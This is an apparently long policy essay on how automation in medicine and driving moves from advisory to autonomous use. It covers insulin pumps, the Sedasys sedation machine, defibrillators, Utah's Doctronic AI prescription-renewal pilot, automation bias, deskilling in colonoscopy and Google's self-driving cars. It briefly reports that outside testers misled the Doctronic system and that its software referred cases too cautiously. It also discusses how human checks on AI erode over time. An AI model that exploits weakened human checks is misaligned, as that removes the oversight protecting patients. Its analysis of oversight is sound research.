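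These pumps span more than one level of automation. During the day a patient can watch the screen and step in, which makes the pump supervised automation. At night, when patients most need the help, the pump acts on its own while its only supervisor sleeps, and wakes that person only if something goes wrong.

### What each stage gave the next

In 2009 Aaron Kowalski, who ran the artificial pancreas project at the charity JDRF, published a plan with six stages, from a pump that switched itself off to a fully automatic system that delivered more than one hormone. JDRF paid for trials and pressed the FDA to say what evidence it would accept. Manufacturers mostly followed the plan's order.

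The engineering is better evidence than a plan alone that one stage caused the next. Every automatic pump doses using readings from the kind of sensor that companies first sold for its display and alarms. The first of those sensors were typically wrong by around 20 per cent, and by 2018 the best were wrong by about 9 or 10 per cent. Patients who bought sensors for the alarms paid for much of that improvement. Their sensors also produced years of readings that engineers could use to test dosing software before trying it on patients.

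The pump that only stopped was probably less important than the alarm sensor. Researchers were already testing fully automatic dosing in hospital rooms by 2006, years before American patients could buy a pump that stopped itself. That pump gave regulators some reassurance about software that interrupts treatment, and may have made the 670G available sooner. Without it, developers of a system like the 670G would still have had a sensor, a pump and a large body of research. Regulators would have done far more to prevent automatic dosing by refusing the alarm sensor than by refusing the pump that stopped.

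Few people would now want either refusal. In many trials, automatic dosing lowered average glucose or lengthened time in range. Its effect on rare harms is less certain. The iLet trial recorded 17.7 episodes of severe low glucose per 100 person-years with the pump and 10.8 with ordinary care, but chance could easily explain that difference in a trial of that size.

### Patients who did not wait

Some patients made the same move from warning to acting much faster. In 2013 John Costik, an engineer whose young son had diabetes, worked out how to send the readings from the boy's glucose sensor to the internet. Dana Lewis, who lived in Seattle and slept through her own sensor's alarms, used Costik's code to build a louder one. With Scott Leibrand she then wrote software that predicted her glucose and recommended what to do. In December 2014 they connected the software to an old Medtronic insulin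 pump with a security flaw that let outside devices send it commands. The pump could then carry out the recommendations by itself. They published the design in 2015 for others to copy.

Lewis went from an alarm to advice to automatic dosing in little more than a year, while the industry took about ten. She needed nobody's approval and the risk was mostly her own, which suggests that regulation did much to determine how fast the industry moved. Hers is one of the clearest cases of advice leading to action, because she kept the same software and had watched its recommendations for months before she let it act on them.

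The FDA warned patients against unauthorised insulin-dosing systems in 2019, after one person received an accidental overdose. Evidence since then has been favourable. Mercedes Burnside and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 97 people in New Zealand to either a patient-designed system or a glucose sensor and an ordinary pump. Those using the patient-designed system spent 14 percentage points more of the day in the target glucose range. In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of an app that patients had written. Several companies already sold automatic insulin pumps by then, so the patients probably contributed mainly by showing how many people wanted one and would accept the risk.

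### A sedation machine that left the market

Sedasys, made by Johnson & Johnson, gave propofol to patients having a colonoscopy or an examination of the stomach. Propofol works and wears off quickly, but slightly too much can stop a patient's breathing. Its US label restricts its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. With Sedasys, the doctor doing the examination and a nurse could give the drug without anyone with that training in the room.

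The clinicians set the dose. The machine tracked oxygen, breathing, heartbeat and blood pressure, and a recorded voice regularly asked the patient to squeeze a handset. If the patient did not respond or began to breathe poorly, the machine reduced or stopped the drug and supplied more oxygen. Like the early insulin pumps, it could lower a dose on its own, but only a person could increase it.

Daniel Pambianco and colleagues (2011) tested Sedasys in a trial of 1,000 patients, half of whom received the usual sedatives from the examining team instead. Patients on the machine had less trouble with low oxygen and recovered faster. The trial did not compare the machine with an anaesthesiologist, although hospitals hoped to save an anaesthesiologist's fee by using it.

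The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed the machine, arguing that a patient can slip from light to deep sedation without warning and that a machine cannot open a blocked airway. An FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for approval in 2009, but the agency refused in 2010. Johnson & Johnson appealed, and the FDA approved the machine in May 2013. Hospitals could use it only on fairly healthy adults, for those two examinations, and for minimal to moderate sedation, with an anaesthesia professional immediately available.

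Hospitals using Sedasys still had to pay for an anaesthesiologist to be nearby, which removed much of the saving. *Robots vs. Anesthesiologists*, in The Wall Street Journal (2013), put the cost of the machine at about $150 a procedure, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesiologist. Insurers often paid the anaesthesiologist's fee separately, so many clinics gained nothing by avoiding it, and some received a share of it. Many doctors also wanted deeper sedation than Sedasys was allowed to provide. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in March 2016.

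Neither a regulator nor a scandal forced the withdrawal of Sedasys. Anaesthesiologists' objections probably helped shape the restrictions, which hurt sales, though the payment rules alone might have been enough to make it fail. Sedasys would have taken over work that an organised profession was paid to do, whereas an insulin pump takes over unpaid work that patients do for themselves and are mostly glad to give up.

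### Defibrillators in the hands of bystanders

In many cardiac arrests the heart quivers instead of beating (ventricular fibrillation). An electric shock can restart a normal rhythm, but the chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth with every minute. Until the late 1970s a doctor or paramedic had to read the heart's tracing and decide whether to give the shock. The automated external defibrillator (AED) reads the tracing through pads on the chest and makes that decision itself. On most models the rescuer still presses a button to give the shock, but a rescuer who cannot read the tracing has no basis for disagreeing with the device's decision. The button is mainly there so that the rescuer can first check that nobody is touching the patient.

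The AED therefore had its authority from the beginning, and the group of people allowed to use it later widened, starting with ambulance crews without paramedic training. American Airlines began to equip its aircraft with AEDs in 1997. Richard Page and colleagues (2000) reviewed 200 uses by the airline and found that the device had advised a shock in all 14 recorded cases of ventricular fibrillation and in none of the others. Terence Valenzuela and colleagues (2000) found that 56 of 105 people with ventricular fibrillation survived in casinos where security guards had defibrillators.

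Untrained bystanders were the next group to use defibrillators. Sherry Caffrey and colleagues (2002) reported that 11 of 18 people with ventricular fibrillation survived at Chicago's airports, where the city had hung defibrillators on the walls. Six of the 11 had rescuers with no training in the device, although three of those rescuers were doctors. In 2004 the FDA allowed Philips to sell a home model without a prescription. Each extension relied on the good record of more highly trained users, as in a slippery slope, and the extension to public places saved lives.

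Automated defibrillators worked less well at home. Gust Bardy and colleagues (2008) gave them to half of about 7,000 heart attack survivors, and the death rate was almost the same in both halves, partly because many cardiac arrests had no witness. The spread of the devices also led to more regulation. The FDA received about 72,000 reports of failures between 2005 and 2014, and in 2015 it began requiring manufacturers to put the devices through its strictest approval process.

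In 1985, before any of this public use, the FDA approved an implanted defibrillator, which needs no rescuer. As with Garmin's emergency landing system, the defibrillator's designers could skip the advisory stage because the person in danger would be unconscious.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Insulin pumps and defibrillators each do one narrow job using a measurable signal. In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Physicians checked every renewal at the start, although Fortune (2026) called it the first time that an AI in the United States had clinical authority without human oversight. Eye-screening software had also already been making decisions alone for years.

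Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 with the power to suspend rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how the company's software renews prescriptions. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their current medicine. The software checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, new illnesses and overdue blood tests. It either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances such as opioids. The drugs it may renew include some that need care, such as blood thinners and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

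The state agreed not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against the software. It also exempted the company from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

Physician review is meant to shrink in three phases. Utah set the same phases, but with pass marks, for a second company, Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

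| Phase | Requests | Physician review | Agreement that Legion must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | Above 98% |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Above 99% |
| Three | All later ones | A monthly sample (5 to 10% for Doctronic) | No figure given |

Doctronic's agreement requires the company to report how often physicians agree with the software but sets no minimum rate. It also lets the head of the AI office amend the company's plan in writing after consulting the licensing division, so changing the checks would not require a new law or agreement.

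Accounts of the phases already differ. Under the agreement, the count covers the first 250 patients "processed through the system". Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, says that the count applies to each group of medicines. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so if these are the groups, physicians could have to check 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10 per cent of cases, which would mean 100 reviews instead of the 1,000 the agreement requires. One of these accounts may just be loosely worded, but the safety of the scheme depends on these numbers, and an outsider can't easily tell which ones apply.

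### What the first results show

During the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a physician. The reviewing physicians, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9 per cent they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. That comes to

0.72 × 0.09 ≈ 0.065

or between six and seven of every 100 cases in which the software would have renewed a drug and the physician would not yet have done so.

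Doctronic prefers a figure of 97 per cent, which counts a renewal as correct if either the first physician or a second one approved it. Only renewals that the first physician had questioned went to a second, so the extra review could raise the score but not lower it. A fairer test would also send some of the approved renewals to a second physician. Neither 91 nor 97 per cent would meet the standard Utah set for Legion, although the state may measure agreement differently for Legion. Utah officials told the medical board in a presentation, *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other.

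The software was also sometimes too cautious. Physicians thought that 31 per cent of the cases it passed to them had not needed their review. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state, however, called overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome" in its data sheet, which ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* quotes.

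Later figures, which local journalists obtained and Bihorac relays, cover January to September. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the software and raised a safety concern. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also reported no serious incidents in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, though outside testers had found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to mislead the system. A few hundred renewals are too few to rule out rare fatal mistakes. The office also said it had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

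### The medical board's objection

In a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the programme. The state refused the next day. In Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials argued that the programme was safe because a physician still reviewed every decision. This answers an objection to phase one, but the board was worried about software renewing prescriptions by itself, which the plan reserves for later phases. In its own letter, the American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety.

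Critics also worry that the software may lack relevant medical information. Alan Smith, who chairs the board but was speaking personally, told the Associated Press, "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now." Writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) noted that no public information shows the system can read laboratory results or a doctor's notes. If it cannot, it could miss an abnormal blood test that the patient doesn't know about.

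Doctronic replies that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, the software's interview may be more thorough than the care it replaces, even if it is less thorough than a proper visit. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) made the same comparison when it weighed whether to require access to the patient's health record against how much information clinicians routinely have when they renew a drug.

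The objections led the state to form a working group with the board, remove one drug from the list, begin an independent review and tighten its requirements on health records. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, had earlier criticized the lack of a planned independent evaluation. But the new review relies on ten volunteer clinicians, and Bihorac points out that it is not an official audit.

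It is also unclear who would be held responsible for a mistake. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue. But according to Jaiswal and colleagues, the company's terms of service disclaim any doctor-patient relationship, cap damages and require private arbitration of disputes.

### From renewals to new prescriptions

Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, thought most of the drugs on the list carried little risk. But in June she warned of "scope creep" in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), saying that people approve one use of AI and "pretty quickly" allow far more than they had planned.

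*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October the state was overseeing pilots from four companies, and that two large health systems had joined. The additions included acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). In April, officials had defended the first pilot by stressing that Doctronic's software could not start a new prescription. But in October, Utah authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

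Mello's prediction had come true within four months, at least in the sense that AI was doing more. Doctronic's pilot contributed something, because the state reused its three phases for Legion and made them stricter. But the office exists to run such experiments and had about 40 more proposals to consider, so other companies would probably have reached Utah's patients even if the office had turned Doctronic away. The state was also still far from autonomous prescribing. After seven months Doctronic was still in the first of its three phases, which is slower progress than the agreement alone would suggest.

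Doctronic wants to expand the use of its system. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company had left all injectable drugs off the first list for safety, but hoped to add some for diabetes and obesity once the system had proved safe and effective. The company has also talked to officials in Arizona and Wyoming.

Federal law is a possible obstacle. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows an AI program to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own rules and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had asked the FDA for permission, and Oskowitz said the company tried not to get "too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side".

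In January 2025 Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the Healthy Technology Act, which would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. An earlier version died in committee, and this one will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The bill is broader than Utah's programme because it would apply nationwide and is not limited to renewals. But it would require each system to have both the state's authorisation and the FDA's approval, clearance or authorisation. The company whose system Utah's patients are using will not say whether it asked the FDA for any of these.

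## Do people check an advisory system less the longer they use it?

Utah plans to reduce doctors' checks on its prescription software in announced phases. Checks can also weaken without any announcement when reviewers stop looking closely at a machine that is nearly always right. The machine is then autonomous in practice, although nobody has decided to give it more than an advisory role.

### How a reliable machine weakens its supervisor

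Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the first full account of this process in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants run by a computer, where an operator had to take over if something went wrong.

People start to check less when the system's output is reliable. Bainbridge cited research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

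An operator who only watches also gets less practice. A skilled operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too. The operator is then less able to catch an error or take over. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because a plant that needs human intervention is probably behaving strangely. The problem was less visible in early automated plants because their operators had learned by running the process by hand. Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience.

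In the last step, weaker checking becomes an argument for removing the person. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 100 of them wrong. At first the person checking them catches 80 of the errors, but after some years only 20. A manager may then reasonably ask whether preventing 20 errors a year is worth paying a full salary, even though the software has not improved. If the manager removes the person, the advisory stage will have helped bring about the autonomous one.

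Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect someone on the first day. Deskilling is a separate problem, in which people lose an ability because a machine now does the task. It takes longer and shows most clearly when the machine is off. People do not always come to trust a system more over time. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

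### Better routine work, worse failures

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher result, and −1 means that it always went with a lower one.

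| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | −0.24 |

The trade-off was sharpest when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, though not all six tested a failure. The boundary falls roughly between Levels 1A and 1B on EASA's scale, both of which are advisory. A tool that finds documents, such as Neutron Enterprise at Diablo Canyon, is on the safer side, but one that recommends which valve to close would not be, even if a person still closed the valve.

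Most of these experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that such results can predict performance in any reasonably complex workplace. In 2020 they reported finding no such trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator. The experiments also compared more and less automated systems, and most did not follow the same people over months of use. People who have used automation for years provide better evidence about the effects of long use.

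### Airline pilots without their computers

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away their automatic systems one at a time. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of those hours in aircraft with a navigation computer.

The 16 pilots had lost little of their skill at flying by hand. Without the autopilot, or the display that shows a pilot how to steer, they mostly kept to the assigned course, height and speed, although only two of them practised this at least sometimes. They had more trouble with the mental work. When they had to navigate by radio beacons, as all of them had once learned to do, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where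 they should abandon the approach, and three descended below the permitted height. Most could still operate the radio equipment, but they made mistakes when they lost track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally keeps track of for them.

The researchers also made instruments fail and switched off the system that normally reports such failures. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off. Pilots who said their airline's training included practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest.

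Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the automation on, compared with 7 per cent when they flew by hand using only the basic instruments. The pilots whose minds wandered most also made the most navigation errors. This fits Bainbridge's account, since pilots get some mental practice from following what the computer is doing but none while daydreaming. But the sample was small and nobody had tested these pilots before they used automation, so some may always have been weaker navigators.

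In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. The trainees' control of the aircraft had held up well, but their memory for procedures had declined significantly. Lack of practice can therefore cause the pattern that Casner's team found, and an airline that only has its pilots steer by hand from time to time may be maintaining the skill that declines least without practice.

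### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Automation bias is easier to demonstrate, because researchers can supply a wrong answer and see who accepts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

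| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers lost almost half their accuracy. The experiment did not measure how often real software misleads radiologists, since nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong and no patient depended on the answers. But it shows that having a qualified person check the software may be a weak safeguard against its errors.

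The size of the effect varies with the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors looked for aneurysms (weak spots in the brain's arteries) with and without AI. When the software marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced doctors called normal fell from 63 to 23 per cent. Among very experienced doctors, it stayed at 63 per cent.

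Readers can also overlook what the software leaves unmarked. Sánchez describes a study in which ten readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without it to 39 per cent with it. This result makes inattention to unmarked areas a more likely explanation for CAD's poor results in Lehman's study.

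People follow bad advice from other people too. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, doctors received the same incorrect advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Unlike a human expert, though, one AI system can give the same wrong advice in hundreds of hospitals.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In 2025, researchers from Poland and other countries reported what looked like deskilling in ordinary medical practice. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera inside the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems draw a box around suspicious tissue on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's work is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

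Four Polish clinics installed such a system in late 2021. In a trial that followed, the date determined whether the AI was on or off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before installation with the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

| Period and method | Examinations | Adenoma found |
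|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI was six percentage points lower than before. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

A change like this could lead a clinic to misjudge its software. If it compared only the two later rows, it would conclude that AI raised detection by 2.9 points. But detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than in the first row, though that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same effect may have inflated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials, where doctors in the comparison group had often been using AI on other days. If so, the case for an advisory system can grow stronger because people who have used it perform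 worse without it.

There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the fall. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start, in autumn, had the largest falls, which would also happen if those early rates had been high by chance. The fall was 15 points among the five women doctors but only 3 points among the 14 men, a difference that deskilling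 would not lead us to expect.

The harm to patients is also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after. The doctors found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. The doctors were still getting regular practice, which supports him. They averaged 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the second period, compared with 42 in the first. If the AI was responsible, they more likely began to look less carefully than lost the skill. Budzyń and colleagues likewise suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused.

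van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, proposed a more favourable reading. Doctors who trust the software to spot growths may put their effort into other tasks, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. The letter calls this "skill reallocation" and considers it unsafe only if a clinic fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the software is missing or wrong. In their published reply, the Polish researchers described their own work as generating a hypothesis and asked for rigorous trials.

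### Attempts to repeat the Polish result

The closest thing to a replication so far found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

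| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was almost the same as their first. The rates of the experienced doctors, who most resemble the Polish ones, hardly changed at any stage.

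Both results could be right. In Poland the doctors switched between AI days and ordinary days, so a habit of waiting for the AI's box could carry over from one day to the next. The Norwegian doctors no longer had AI in the last stage, so any effect may have worn off, as Pedersen and colleagues point out. The Norwegian count also included only larger growths, while the Polish doctors may have been missing small ones. With six experienced doctors, the estimate is imprecise enough that the data are compatible with a true fall from 28 to about 23 per cent.

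Japanese researchers studied doctors in a situation more like the Polish one, using AI for some patients and not for others. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* covers a single centre from 2021 to 2023. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies. Those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others did not change significantly. Okumura's team wrote in *Reply to Henry and East*, in February 2026, that working with AI may even have taught the better doctors something. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a small loss of skill from using AI.

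*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, although the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Trainees might instead be expected to suffer most, since they have no earlier skill to fall back on.

On this evidence, deskilling in colonoscopy is possible but unproven, and a large, lasting loss looks unlikely. These studies all began in 2021 or soon after and used software that only marked growths. A system that also decided which growths to remove would cross the line that Onnasch's team identified and might have a stronger effect.

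### Why Google gave up driver assistance

The clearest example of a company changing its plans because people stopped checking comes from driving. Google began working on self-driving cars in 2009, and by 2012 it had a system that could handle motorways while a person watched. The company considered selling it as driver assistance and lent cars to employees for their commutes. The volunteers promised in writing to watch the road, and they knew that a camera was recording them. One still turned round at 65 miles an hour to look for a laptop in the back seat. John Krafcik, who later ran the project, told Reuters in 2017 that the recordings also showed people putting on make-up and one person asleep. He called the findings "pretty scary".

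Google dropped the product and set out to build a car that never needed its passenger to take over. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016, and in 2020 it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. By the end of 2025 it ran these taxis in five American metropolitan areas and had provided about 14 million trips that year.

Waymo skipped driver assistance as a product, but trained employees still supervised its cars from behind the wheel for years while engineers collected data and corrected faults. As with Rio Tinto's ore trains, the supervised stage tested a system that the company already intended to run without a driver.

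Tesla took the other route and has sold driver assistance since 2015. It tells owners of its most advanced version, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), to watch the road at all times. In June 2025 it started a taxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides there without an employee. Customers' cars still needed a supervising driver in early 2026. Tesla trains its software on recordings from those cars, so the first step did help with the next. But Waymo carried members of the public without a driver more than five years before Tesla did, so selling driver assistance was not a necessary stage.

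Google based its view that the middle step is dangerous on a small group of its own employees, and it had an interest in explaining why its rivals' products were unsafe. Later research gives that view some support. In 2021 Ian Reagan and colleagues, from an American insurers' research institute, reported on drivers who had borrowed partly automated cars for four weeks. Those whose cars could steer to stay in lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention at the end as at the beginning. This is one of the few direct measurements of people checking less over time, but it covered only 20 drivers, about half of whom had the steering system. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the wider research on partial automation as mixed, with some studies reporting that drivers looked away from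 the road much more.

Crash investigations show that inattention can be fatal. In 2024 the US road safety regulator concluded an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, reporting at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system had apparently played a part. It also found 211 crashes in which an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. These numbers don't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because they leave out the crashes it prevented. The insurers' institute said in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

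Professional supervisors fail as well. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the employee behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one.

The middle step therefore seems riskier than a simple ladder of levels suggests, at least when the system fails so rarely that watching it is boring and a mistake leaves only seconds to react. A doctor reading a colonoscopy or a mammogram has time to look again. Whether skipping the middle step is safer depends on how good the system is. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 57 million miles, but a company that removed the driver from a worse system would have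 removed the last protection against its mistakes. Google's experience is also an awkward precedent for critics of automation. The company responded to evidence that people had stopped checking by automating further, so a critic who had used the same evidence to argue for better supervision would have lost the argument.

### Can people stay vigilant?

Designers and trainers reply that none of this is inevitable. Some of their remedies are supported by evidence, but the simplest, telling people about the problem, has the least. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult a language model that gave seriously wrong advice in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the other half. The course did not remove the effect. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

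People appear to check an advisory system more thoroughly if they have experienced its failures than if they have only been warned about them. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained students to run a simulated life-support system with an automatic aid. Those who saw the aid make mistakes during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis.

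Operators can also be tested at random during ordinary work. Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tell the screener whether the weapon was real. They do this because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback restored some of the lost accuracy.

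Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A hidden test can avoid this loss of trust if people learn straight away that it was a test and nobody acts on the false result. Such tests also measure what share of errors people catch, so a hospital could see its staff's rate fall from 80 to 60 per cent and respond before it reached 20. This measurement would be equally useful for people who approve an AI agent's actions one after another. Inserting false alarms would be harder in a cockpit or an operating theatre, where a person may act on them within seconds.

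Interface design can make checking easier or force people to do it. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late. She also thought that if people must check a computer's decisions, it should use methods and work at a speed that they can follow. Many developers now add an explanation to each recommendation, but Sánchez argues that explanations produced after the fact can increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. A stronger method is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared designs of this kind with ordinary explanations in a 2021 experiment with 199 people. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants rated the most effective ones lowest.

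Practice is the usual answer to deskilling. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or use simulators if that is impossible. Casner and colleagues recommended more practice in navigation and in diagnosing faults, and noted good evidence that fairly simple computer simulators can maintain such skills. They were less confident that airlines can train pilots to monitor automation more actively, because it is hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

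For colonoscopy, van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduling some work with the AI off and keeping separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. The records are a good idea, particularly if a clinic starts them before it installs the software. The scheduled work may not be enough, because the Polish doctors were already doing almost half their examinations without AI when their detection rate fell. If the rate fell because they made less effort on the days without AI, more such days would not necessarily raise it.

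Most of these remedies also take time that the machine was meant to save. A radiologist who reads each image before seeing the software's marks works no faster than before, and a hospital that added hidden tests and practice sessions would lose some of the labour savings seen in MASAI. Organisations are more tempted to cut these remedies as years pass without an accident, which is when staff need them most.

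## Do safety regulators block the next step or prepare it?

When an organisation neglects its own checks, a regulator can insist on them. Regulators also decide how a company gets permission for its next step, and a company that knows what evidence it will need can prepare years ahead. Rules can link one step to the next through a planned sequence of guidance, approvals that compare a new product with an old one, or exemptions that begin as trials.

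### EASA's guidance for each level

EASA has written its AI guidance in order of level, starting with Level 1. It described that first paper as a baseline that it would refine for Levels 2 and 3.

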